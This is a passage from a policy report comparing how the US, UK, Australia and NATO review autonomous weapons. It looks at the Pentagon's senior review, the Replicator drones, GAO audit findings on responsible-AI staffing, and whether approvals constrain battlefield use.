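The same announcement created a Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce with exemptions from "standard financial and procedural controls". The scope of those exemptions matters because the taskforce's work includes swarms of uncrewed systems. The government promised that the taskforce would follow strict policies and assurance processes, which suggests that JSP 936 still applies, although the government did not name it. In the Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), defence leaders promised to develop a legal and ethical framework for AI. The ministry's timetable requires a review of JSP 936 at least every two years, and the version described here dates from November 2024.

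### Australia's system of control

Australia explained its "system of control" in a 2019 informal paper for the UN talks in Geneva. Under this system, a military controls force through everything around a weapon, including law, design, testing, training and orders, rather than through a single decision. The Australian Permanent Mission in Geneva had argued along these lines the year before in *CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties*, calling for more attention to how modern militaries exercise control. It also called a ban on autonomous weapons premature and said that uncontrolled or unpredictable systems had "no military utility".

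The Patriot shootdown of the British Tornado shows why this approach is attractive. The shootdown had several causes, and someone who examined only one could easily have missed the danger. The weakness is that a system with many controls may never require a named person to approve the weapon. Testers can assume that commanders will restrict the weapon's use, while commanders assume that testers have found its faults.

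Opinio Juris' *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024) found that military AI policy generally lacked a way to turn broad principles into a legal standard that engineers can measure. Australia offered its system of control as a way to fill this gap, but had not yet published its principles for responsible military AI. The system is therefore a statement of policy, and there appears to be no public example of it stopping or changing a weapon.

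Legal review is the firmer part of the Australian approach because it applies to any new weapon, whether a rifle or an autonomous drone. Officials can therefore begin a review without first settling what counts as autonomous. The Parliament of Australia's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons related issues* noted that no internationally agreed definition exists and used one from the Australian Human Rights Commission.

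The lawyers still have to know how reviewing an autonomous weapon differs from reviewing other weapons. Australia held expert meetings on this subject and submitted a working paper about them to the UN. The paper appears in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. The meetings are evidence that Australia has worked on the review method, but they don't show the outcome of any review.

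### NATO's review board

Armed forces that fight together use weapons approved under one another's rules. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, compares the standards of Australia's partners. The United States requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", while NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". The site attributes "appropriate human oversight" to the UK's JSP 936, but that document also bases its policy on "meaningful human control", a phrase the United States has resisted for years.

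NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board is meant to help with this problem. According to JSP 936, the board is developing a certification standard for responsible AI and advice on managing risk. With a shared standard, a British officer could avoid having to work out what an ally's test results mean. But the description in JSP 936 doesn't include any power to approve or refuse a weapon, and a certificate would show only that a system met the standard, not that a particular government should use it. The British account is two years old and describes work in progress. No weapon is publicly known to have received a certificate.

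### Design choices

The four arrangements answer the same questions in different ways.

| | United States | United Kingdom | Australia | NATO's board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a review? | A weapon that selects its own targets, unless exempt | Any use of AI within JSP 936 | Any new weapon, for its legality | No known trigger for individual weapons |
| Who decides? | Three senior officials at each stage | The project's organisation, a central committee, a senior official or ministers, depending on the grade | The government; no public list of approvers for autonomous weapons | Member states keep the decision |
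| Does anyone outside take part? | Not in the review; Congress receives notice of waivers | Outside experts have advised on policy, not on approvals | No known role in individual reviews | Not publicly clear |
| What is public? | The directive | Part 1 of JSP 936, panel minutes and a summary of assurance statements | Policy statements and papers for the UN | General principles |
| Is there a record of use? | A 2019 statement that no weapon had yet needed the review | Appointments, briefings and yearly statements, but no decisions on weapons | Meetings about method, but no published reviews | Plans for a standard |

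A review requirement based on what a weapon does is easier to check than one based on risk. An investigator can establish whether a drone selected its own target, but reasonable people may disagree about whether its remaining risk was moderate or major. A risk-based requirement is better at covering software that leaves a person formally in charge. A system whose operator approves 360 targets an hour by reflex does not require American senior review, but a British team would have to grade its risk and could find it severe.

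A government could use both methods, sending every weapon that selects its own targets to senior officials, whatever its grade, and grading everything else. This would create more work for people who are already in short supply, at least in Britain.

The American model gives three officials a veto, while a tiered approval system reserves senior attention for the hardest cases. It can also have a minister make the decision, which members of Parliament can then question. The system works only if staff at the lower levels refer the right cases to senior officials. An official from outside the project could check the grade, much as the American working group could check claims that a weapon is exempt. JSP 936 recommends independent ethics assurance for large or ethically significant projects but does not require it.

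Secrecy limits what outsiders can do, but they could do more than they do now. Members of the British panel already accept confidentiality, so a few of them could examine individual weapons if they had security clearance and far more time than the two hours a quarter expected under their terms. They would have to give up some freedom to criticise in public, which campaigners might refuse to do.

Governments could publish more about their reviews without exposing a weapon's weaknesses. For example, they could report each year how many systems they reviewed at each level and how many they approved, sent back or refused. An enemy would learn almost nothing from these counts about how to defeat the weapons.

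## Whether the reviews constrain military AI in practice

The senior review can keep a dangerous autonomous weapon from troops only if the services submit the weapons that need approval, the reviewers have enough staff and information to judge them, and the reviewers refuse some weapons or insist on changes. Commanders also have to keep to the approved uses.

A failure at any step lets faulty weapons through, and small failures add up. Suppose the services develop 20 autonomous weapons with a serious fault. They submit 16 of them, the reviewers find the fault in 12, and they refuse or correct nine. Eleven faulty weapons then reach troops. If the correction for three of the nine was a rule against using the weapon near towns, and commanders ignore that rule in a crisis, the total rises to 14. In this invented example, the review fails to stop more than half of the faulty weapons even though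 each step mostly works.

The review could also deter proposals without refusing any. Engineers or commanders who expect a long struggle for approval may never propose an autonomous weapon, which would leave no refusal and no file. An empty record could therefore mean that the review does nothing or that it discourages nearly everyone.

### What the department has disclosed

The clearest official statement dates from March 2019, more than six years after the directive was issued, when a spokesperson said that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". Breaking Defense's *Fear & Loathing In AI* (2019) quoted the statement in its coverage of the Army's clumsy announcement of a targeting system called ATLAS, which had led to headlines about "AI-powered killing machines". The department had good reason to reassure the public, and saying that no weapon had needed a review helped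 it do so. Because the spokesperson said "required", the statement could be true even if programmes had found some weapons exempt or the Deputy Secretary had waived some reviews.

The Congressional Research Service long gave a similar account. In an edition of its primer updated in November 2022 and quoted by Human Rights Watch, it wrote that no weapon "is known to have gone through" the review because the United States was not known to be developing such weapons. It left that sentence out of the March 2026 edition and now writes only that senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the country is developing or has developed such weapons. The new wording may reflect caution rather than new information.

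After the 2023 reissue, officials stopped saying whether any weapon had gone through review. Five days after the new text took effect, campaigners asked an official whether any had been reviewed under the old one. The official declined to comment on individual weapons but said the department was "constantly having conversations" about which ones needed review. Four years earlier, the department had been willing to answer almost the same question.

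Reporters also failed to get details about particular weapons. According to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, Horowitz described the working group that summer as a clearing house for people unsure whether their weapon needed approval, but would not discuss any particular weapon. A spokesperson gave the same reply in September and, when asked whether silence was official policy, had nothing to add and gave no reason for it.

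In August 2023 a senior department expert on autonomy and AI told DefenseScoop that "we have started that process", that the details were "not unclassified", and that the department was putting the rigour of the reissued directive into practice. If that was accurate, some work on reviews had begun within seven months of the reissue. But the "process" could mean anything from setting up the working group to deciding on a finished weapon, so the remark does not establish that the three officials had approved or refused anything.

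In December 2024, DefenseScoop (2024) still found officials "tight-lipped" about which weapons had gone through review and with what result. Congress was then about to order a yearly report to the congressional defense committees through its defence act for 2025, with the first due by 31 December 2025. According to AGORA's summary of the *Servicemember Quality of Life Improvement and National Defense Authorization Act*, the report must list the lethal autonomous weapons that the department has approved, has exempted by waiver, is still reviewing or has not approved, with dates. The department may put material in a classified annex.

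The first report does not appear to have become public. The Congressional Research Service's primer, updated three months after the deadline, described the reporting requirement but gave no figures. Tan wrote in Just Security in 2026 that nobody had reported the US military deploying an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but that the department had not directly denied deploying one. The figure of zero from 2019 seems to be the only number the department has given publicly.

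### The Replicator drones

Replicator should have been a good test of whether the services submit their weapons for review. Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks launched the programme in 2023 to field several thousand cheap drones within two years and counter China's larger forces. Officials also wanted a repeatable way for the department to adopt new technology faster. Both aims would have pushed programmes towards the point where the directive requires senior review, since one person can hardly steer hundreds of drones, and a drone that depends on a radio link is of little use where an enemy jams it.

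Hicks had also signed the 2023 directive and, as Deputy Secretary, could waive the senior review. She was therefore responsible for both the programme's deadline and the rule that could delay the programme. She may have handled both responsibilities well, but if the programme had asked to skip a review, she would have decided the request while also being the programme's most senior sponsor.

Replicator's managers did pay attention to the directive. DefenseScoop's *DIU consults Pentagon policy shop to move Replicator technology at ‘responsible speed’* (2024) reported that officials at the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, were working closely with the policy office on how the rules applied. This is encouraging but weak evidence about what followed, because a team that wanted to keep its drones just outside the review would also have started by asking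 which drones needed it.

It is not public whether any Replicator systems needed senior approval. Hicks told reporters that the systems were "not synonymous" with autonomous weapons, which could mean that all of them were exempt or that a few needed approval. Fourteen organisations, including the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, wrote to ask whether Replicator would involve autonomous lethal force, but the Pentagon declined to reply. Public Citizen notes that most public information about the programme came from Hicks's speeches, the manufacturers and anonymous officials.

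The programme was also smaller than planned. WTMA's *Trump Pushes Massive Drone Surge Despite Replicator Issues* (2025) reports a Congressional Research Service finding that the department had fielded only "hundreds" of systems by the August 2025 deadline. There is no sign that the senior review caused the shortfall. If it had, the programme's supporters would have had reason to say so, and Hegseth's later orders on cutting delays would have been an obvious place to mention it.

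The shortfall also limits Replicator's value as evidence of whether the reviews constrain military AI. Hundreds of drones of a few types would need no senior approval if an operator chose each drone's targets. Later work under the programme focused on shooting down enemy drones, and supervised defences of that kind are often exempt too.

### Five explanations for the thin record

There are at least five possible reasons why so little is known about completed reviews, and each would leave different evidence. Few weapons may have qualified for review, or most weapons with some autonomy may be exempt. The department may be keeping the reviews secret. The prospect of review may also deter programmes from proposing autonomous weapons, or lead them to design weapons specifically to avoid it.

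| Explanation | What the committees' yearly list would contain | What else one would expect to find |
|---|---|---|
| Few weapons qualify | Few entries at first, then more as the technology matures | Autonomous attack weapons that are still prototypes or experiments |
| Secrecy | Several weapons, mostly in the classified annex | Officials who will describe the process but not its results |
| Deterrence | Few entries, even where the technology is ready | Programmes that drop autonomous functions and give the approval process as their reason |
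| Exemption | Few entries | Many written findings of exemption, mostly for defences and for weapons with operator-selected targets |
| Design to avoid review | Few entries | Weapons that could select targets but for a software setting or an order, with documents showing that avoiding review was the motive |

Even the classified list would settle only part of this. A long list would suggest that secrecy is the explanation, but a short one would fit the other four explanations about equally well. Telling those four apart would require the records in which programmes explain why their weapons are exempt. The yearly report has no category for exempt weapons, and programmes do not have to send the records to anyone outside.

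The small number of qualifying weapons and the exemptions together probably explain most of the record up to 2019. The United States had used weapons that choose their own targets for decades, but mainly for defence. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) gives the example of the Phalanx gun, which the Navy has deployed since 1980 and recently used against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea. Like Aegis, it defends crewed ships and is exempt from senior review.

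The exemptions are less helpful in explaining the years since. They do not cover a drone that flies out to hunt for targets, and demand for such weapons has grown. Horowitz argues that the war in Ukraine showed that AI-enabled weapons are useful and that remotely piloted ones are vulnerable to jamming. He also argues that the US military is preparing to fight in the Pacific without reliable communications. If the department is building weapons for those conditions, some should have reached the senior officials for review by now.

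Some autonomous weapons projects may be missing from the review records because they are still prototypes or experiments, which need no approval. Tan mentions Project Whiplash, an effort to build armed autonomous jet skis, as one project that could eventually produce a fully autonomous weapon. A project like that would not appear in the records until late in the project.

The department reported zero reviews in 2019 but refused to give a number in 2023. The refusal makes it slightly more likely that reviews have happened. If the number were still zero, officials could have said so and avoided months of questions. But a careful press office might also decide never to comment, so that nobody could work out from its silence when the first review took place.

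The department has a legitimate reason to hide some details. An enemy who knew which American drones could attack without a radio link would know which ones jamming would not stop. A yearly total would reveal much less. The department has not explained why it cannot publish one, and the secrecy protects the department from criticism at least as much as it protects the weapons.

The best testimony that fear of the review holds weapons back comes from Horowitz, whose office rewrote the directive. Myths that Allen had tried to correct in 2022, such as a supposed ban on autonomous weapons, were still around in 2025. Horowitz writes that they create barriers "due to fear of bureaucratic constraints" rather than because of the state of the technology. Even a senior Air Force official once promised "meaningful human control", which is the campaigners' standard, not the department's.

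This account is plausible, but Horowitz does not name a weapon that anyone abandoned for this reason and, having helped write the policy, has some reason to blame misunderstandings of it instead of the policy itself. Horowitz calls the review "a simple checklist", while Allen, who also knows the directive well, described it for CSIS as "incredibly rigorous". Both descriptions could be accurate, since the list has only seven conditions but the evidence for one of them may take two years of testing to collect, which would matter more to a programme manager with a deadline than the length of the list.

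If people are being deterred from proposing autonomous weapons, that is a real constraint but a crude one. Officials reviewing a weapon can distinguish a drone that attacks warships in mid-ocean from one that attacks people in towns, but someone who wrongly believes both are illegal will propose neither. The effect would also be temporary, because it depends partly on ignorance of the rules. Horowitz wants the department to correct the myths, and if it succeeds, people will start proposing the weapons they had held back, and officials will have to review them.

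**Design to avoid review.** According to Tan, some weapons "can now operate fully autonomously" but forces field them as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone". Anduril's Altius drones may be an example, since an operator reportedly makes the final decision on each attack. Such weapons can avoid review because the exemptions in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* depend on how a weapon is "intended to be used".

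The fact that a weapon stays outside the review does not show that anyone was trying to avoid it. Tan gives several other reasons for limiting a weapon's autonomy, including the risk of hacking, unexpected interactions with its surroundings and attacks on the wrong target. Commanders may also want to make the decision themselves. Showing that avoidance was the motive would take internal documents, such as a requirement that a programme rewrote soon after the working group told it the weapon needed approval. No such document appears to be public.

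Avoiding review would not always be bad. If a team wants to skip two rounds of approval and so builds a drone that physically cannot attack until an operator confirms the target, the directive has changed the weapon without any official having to read a file. That is arguably the least burdensome form of restraint the policy could produce. The restraint is much weaker if the team leaves the autonomous function in the software and relies on an instruction in the manual.

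On the available evidence, exemptions and a shortage of qualifying weapons are enough to explain the count of zero reviews in 2019. Secrecy makes it impossible to tell whether the number has remained close to zero since 2023. Deterrence and deliberate avoidance of review are both credible, but nobody has shown how many weapons either has affected.

### Whether the reviewers can judge what they receive

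The department does not appear to have published how many people prepare senior reviews or how long they spend on each one. The closest evidence is a GAO audit of related work, published on 14 October 2026. *Artificial Intelligence* examined the department's guidance on "responsible AI", meaning its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. GAO did not audit the senior review, and the guidance covers all AI, in weapons and elsewhere.

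The department adopted its ethical principles for AI in February 2020. A memo in May 2021 added six "tenets" on matters such as oversight and testing, and a 2022 plan divided the work into 64 "lines of effort" for particular offices to carry out. Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, told Eisner that the memo's tenets were "not a department instruction", although people building AI at the Pentagon understood them to be important.

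The guidance still matters to the senior review because the officials must check the plans for keeping a weapon in line with the ethical principles. The department's AI office oversees the guidance and has a seat in the working group. If the office is short of staff, the officials may get weaker advice on whether those plans are adequate.

GAO asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. The ten parts were the five armed services under the department, two intelligence agencies, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. The projects included automatic target recognition, surveillance processing and help with tactical decisions. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) places the survey between 12 June and 14 August 2025.

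| What GAO asked about | Answers from the ten officials |
|---|---|
| Risks in operational use | Six had identified some; four had not |
| The project's requirements | Four reported that they were not aligned with the responsible AI tenets |
| Continuous monitoring after deployment | Seven expected it; three did not know |
| Oversight bodies in guidance | Nine organisations had set them up or begun to |
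| Oversight activities in guidance | Seven organisations had taken steps to set them up |

Every system that recognises targets carries some risk in combat, and a team that has written its risks down is better placed to reduce them. The six projects with identified risks are therefore not necessarily the worrying ones. The four teams that had identified none may have had harmless projects or may not have looked hard enough, and the survey answers do not show which.

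The answers about requirements are more troubling, because engineers build and test a system against its requirements. If no requirement covers monitoring, a system that cannot be monitored can still pass its tests. The answers do not prove that four projects were breaking rules, however. EconoTimes says "no requirements matched" the tenets in these cases, which could mean that a team had not yet written any. Czyz told Eisner that some projects were at an early stage, and most of the officials had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets.

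Ten projects is also a small sample. The department reported 378 uses of AI in February 2026, and officials thought the true number was probably higher. Even if GAO had picked the ten at random, four out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere between about 12% and 74%. GAO did not aim for a random sample, and cautioned that its findings could not be used to estimate how common any problem was across the department. They are good evidence that such gaps exist, but we can't tell from them how often weapons still have those gaps when they reach the senior officials.

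Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), which summarises the audit, describes two written responses that bear more directly on what a reviewer could find out. The Air Force complained that the data, algorithms or characteristics of suppliers' proprietary models were not transparent, and the Marine Corps said it had no access to the responsible AI tools on classified networks. A service can only put what it knows into an approval package. If the company that trained a drone's recognition software will not disclose which images it used, the three senior officials can ask, but there may be nobody in the government who knows.

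The audit's firmest findings concern the Responsible AI Division. A 2023 memo authorised ten posts for it, including an ethicist, but *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that only three had been filled by February 2026. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the others while the AI office was reorganising under the research under secretary. The division is also supposed to build trust through rigorous testing and monitoring while streamlining "policy/regulatory barriers", and these tasks can conflict. With three people, it is unlikely to do both well.

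The department's main forum for solving responsible AI problems, a working council set up in 2021, did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. During the gap, four organisations ran into problems they thought the council could have helped with. For example, the Joint Staff had trouble coordinating work under the 2022 plan, and the Air Force struggled to learn how others were setting up oversight. The council has since resumed meeting. But it has no charter setting out its duties or how often it should meet, and Bot Mutiny quotes GAO's warning that it "is at risk of lapsing again".

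The council is separate from the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, which is supposed to have a charter. But outsiders learned of the council's lapse only when auditors asked, more than a year after meetings had resumed. If the working group stopped meeting, the public would probably find out just as late.

By April 2026, the department had completed about 55% of its plan, with 29 of the 64 lines of effort unfinished, according to the AI office's records. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) compared that with the department's published targets of 76% by the end of the 2025 fiscal year and 84% a year later. The same article reports that the AI office counted finished tasks but did not measure whether they had made AI any more trustworthy.

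The shortage of specialists is not new. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that the department could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which jobs needed AI skills. Without that information, the department would struggle to tell whether it had enough people to judge autonomous weapons. The independent test office, whose experts also advise the working group, has lost staff as well.

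In October 2026, GAO recommended that the AI office give the council a charter and address the division's staffing needs. The department agreed to both recommendations by email, but by 22 October it had carried out neither, and it did not answer when Eisner asked when it would. Only eight days had passed since publication, so the delay means little by itself. Some of GAO's earlier recommendations on AI staffing and coordination were still open in May 2026, and GAO suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to act on them.

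Hegseth has objected to oversight of this kind on principle. In a speech in January 2026, he called it unacceptable that the department ran on "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years". He has a point about the council, since a committee that meets rarely and has no defined job is a poor use of time. But understaffing usually slows reviews, so filling the seven empty posts might shorten the delays he complained about. Leaving them empty makes it more likely that quick decisions will be uninformed.

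### Refusals and changes

No refusal under the directive has become public, nor has any case in which the senior officials made a service change a weapon. The public record is too limited to show that the reviews are a formality, since outsiders cannot calculate an approval rate without knowing how many requests there were.

Even a 100 percent approval rate would be hard to interpret, because it could result from good screening before the formal request or from officials approving weapons without reading the files. The working group can tell a service about a weakness long before the request, and the head of the service must screen the weapon before submitting it. If both do their jobs, the officials will mostly see weapons that deserve approval.

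Telling the two apart would require knowing how many packages the officials returned, what conditions they attached and how much a weapon changed between its two approvals. The yearly reports could help a little. A weapon listed as "not approved" has clearly been refused. Because the list includes dates, the committees could also spot a weapon that had been under review for three years. The directive sets no deadline, and a delay that long would amount to a refusal in practice. But a request that a service withdrew after a discouraging conversation might not appear in the list.

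Horowitz's article gives an example of what would be likely to pass, a future air-to-air missile for use where communications do not work. A commander authorises the use of force and an operator launches the missile, which then uses computer vision to find a target and cannot be called back. Horowitz considers this an adequate exercise of human judgment, and thinks the main difference from today's radar-guided missiles is a smarter seeker.

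The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft is a drone that flies with a piloted fighter, and in the current design a human pilot oversees any use of force. Horowitz imagines a later version that attacks enemy bombers by itself, and thinks it could be acceptable once tests showed that it identified them accurately. An autonomous tank would be much harder to approve, because it could meet so many kinds of target in so many settings. It would probably need close supervision and a narrower mission. Weapons that had to decide whether an individual person was a combatant would be even harder to approve.

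If the senior officials agree with this former official, the review restrains weapons most where civilians are most at risk and rather little at sea and in the air, which would be sensible. But this is one person's opinion, and the officials now in those posts may disagree. The services may also never propose the weapons most likely to fail review.

Horowitz also argues that the conditions for approval place no "undue burden" on a service, because they bring together requirements that every weapon already has to meet. Perhaps unintentionally, this argument implies a limit on what the review can achieve. If it is right, a weapon that fails the senior review should already have failed its tests or its legal review. The senior officials add a second look by people who do not work for the service that wants the weapon. That is valuable when the first look was poor, for instance because a service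 marked its own tests, but it will rarely stop a weapon that the ordinary process handled properly.

This makes the lack of refusals weaker evidence against the reviews, but it also undercuts the claim that the senior review is the main American safeguard against dangerous autonomous weapons. Most of the protection would have to come from the ordinary process, where officials have been cutting time and staff.

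### Use after approval

Approval constrains a weapon only while troops use it as the officials expected. No violation by a US commander is publicly known. But there is no public list of approved weapons or their limits, so an outsider who saw a drone attack a convoy could not tell whether the officials had allowed that use.

Commanders would be most tempted to exceed an approval, or an exemption, in battle. Suppose a drone's software can choose targets but its operator has to confirm each one. An enemy jams the radio, and the unit is losing vehicles. If only a setting on the control screen prevents the drone from attacking by itself, the commander can switch it in a few seconds, which would change how the directive classifies the weapon. The directive forbids this without specific approval, but the officials who could give it are in Washington.

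A disputed case from Libya shows how hard it can be to establish afterwards what a weapon did. The Kargu-2 is a Turkish attack drone, and its manufacturer, STM, maintains that an operator carries out its strike missions from start to finish. A 2021 United Nations report described its possible use by Libyan government forces against supply convoys and retreating fighters, with no data link between the operators and the drones. According to Just Security, some analysts concluded that the drones had been fully autonomous, which STM disputes. There is no record of how the drones were actually used, and the dispute has never been settled. American rules did not apply, but it would be just as hard to establish what an American drone had done.

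The department would need monitoring to notice such a difference in its own forces, so the three officials who did not know whether their systems would be monitored are more important than their small number suggests. They worked on the projects and would probably have known if monitoring had been part of the design. Seven others did expect monitoring, but the survey did not test whether their plans would work in combat.

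Monitoring would be easier if each weapon recorded its operating mode, the target it attacked and who, if anyone, had confirmed the target. Investigators could then compare that record with the approval. Keeping such a record would be easy for a drone that comes back, but much harder for one that destroys itself on impact.
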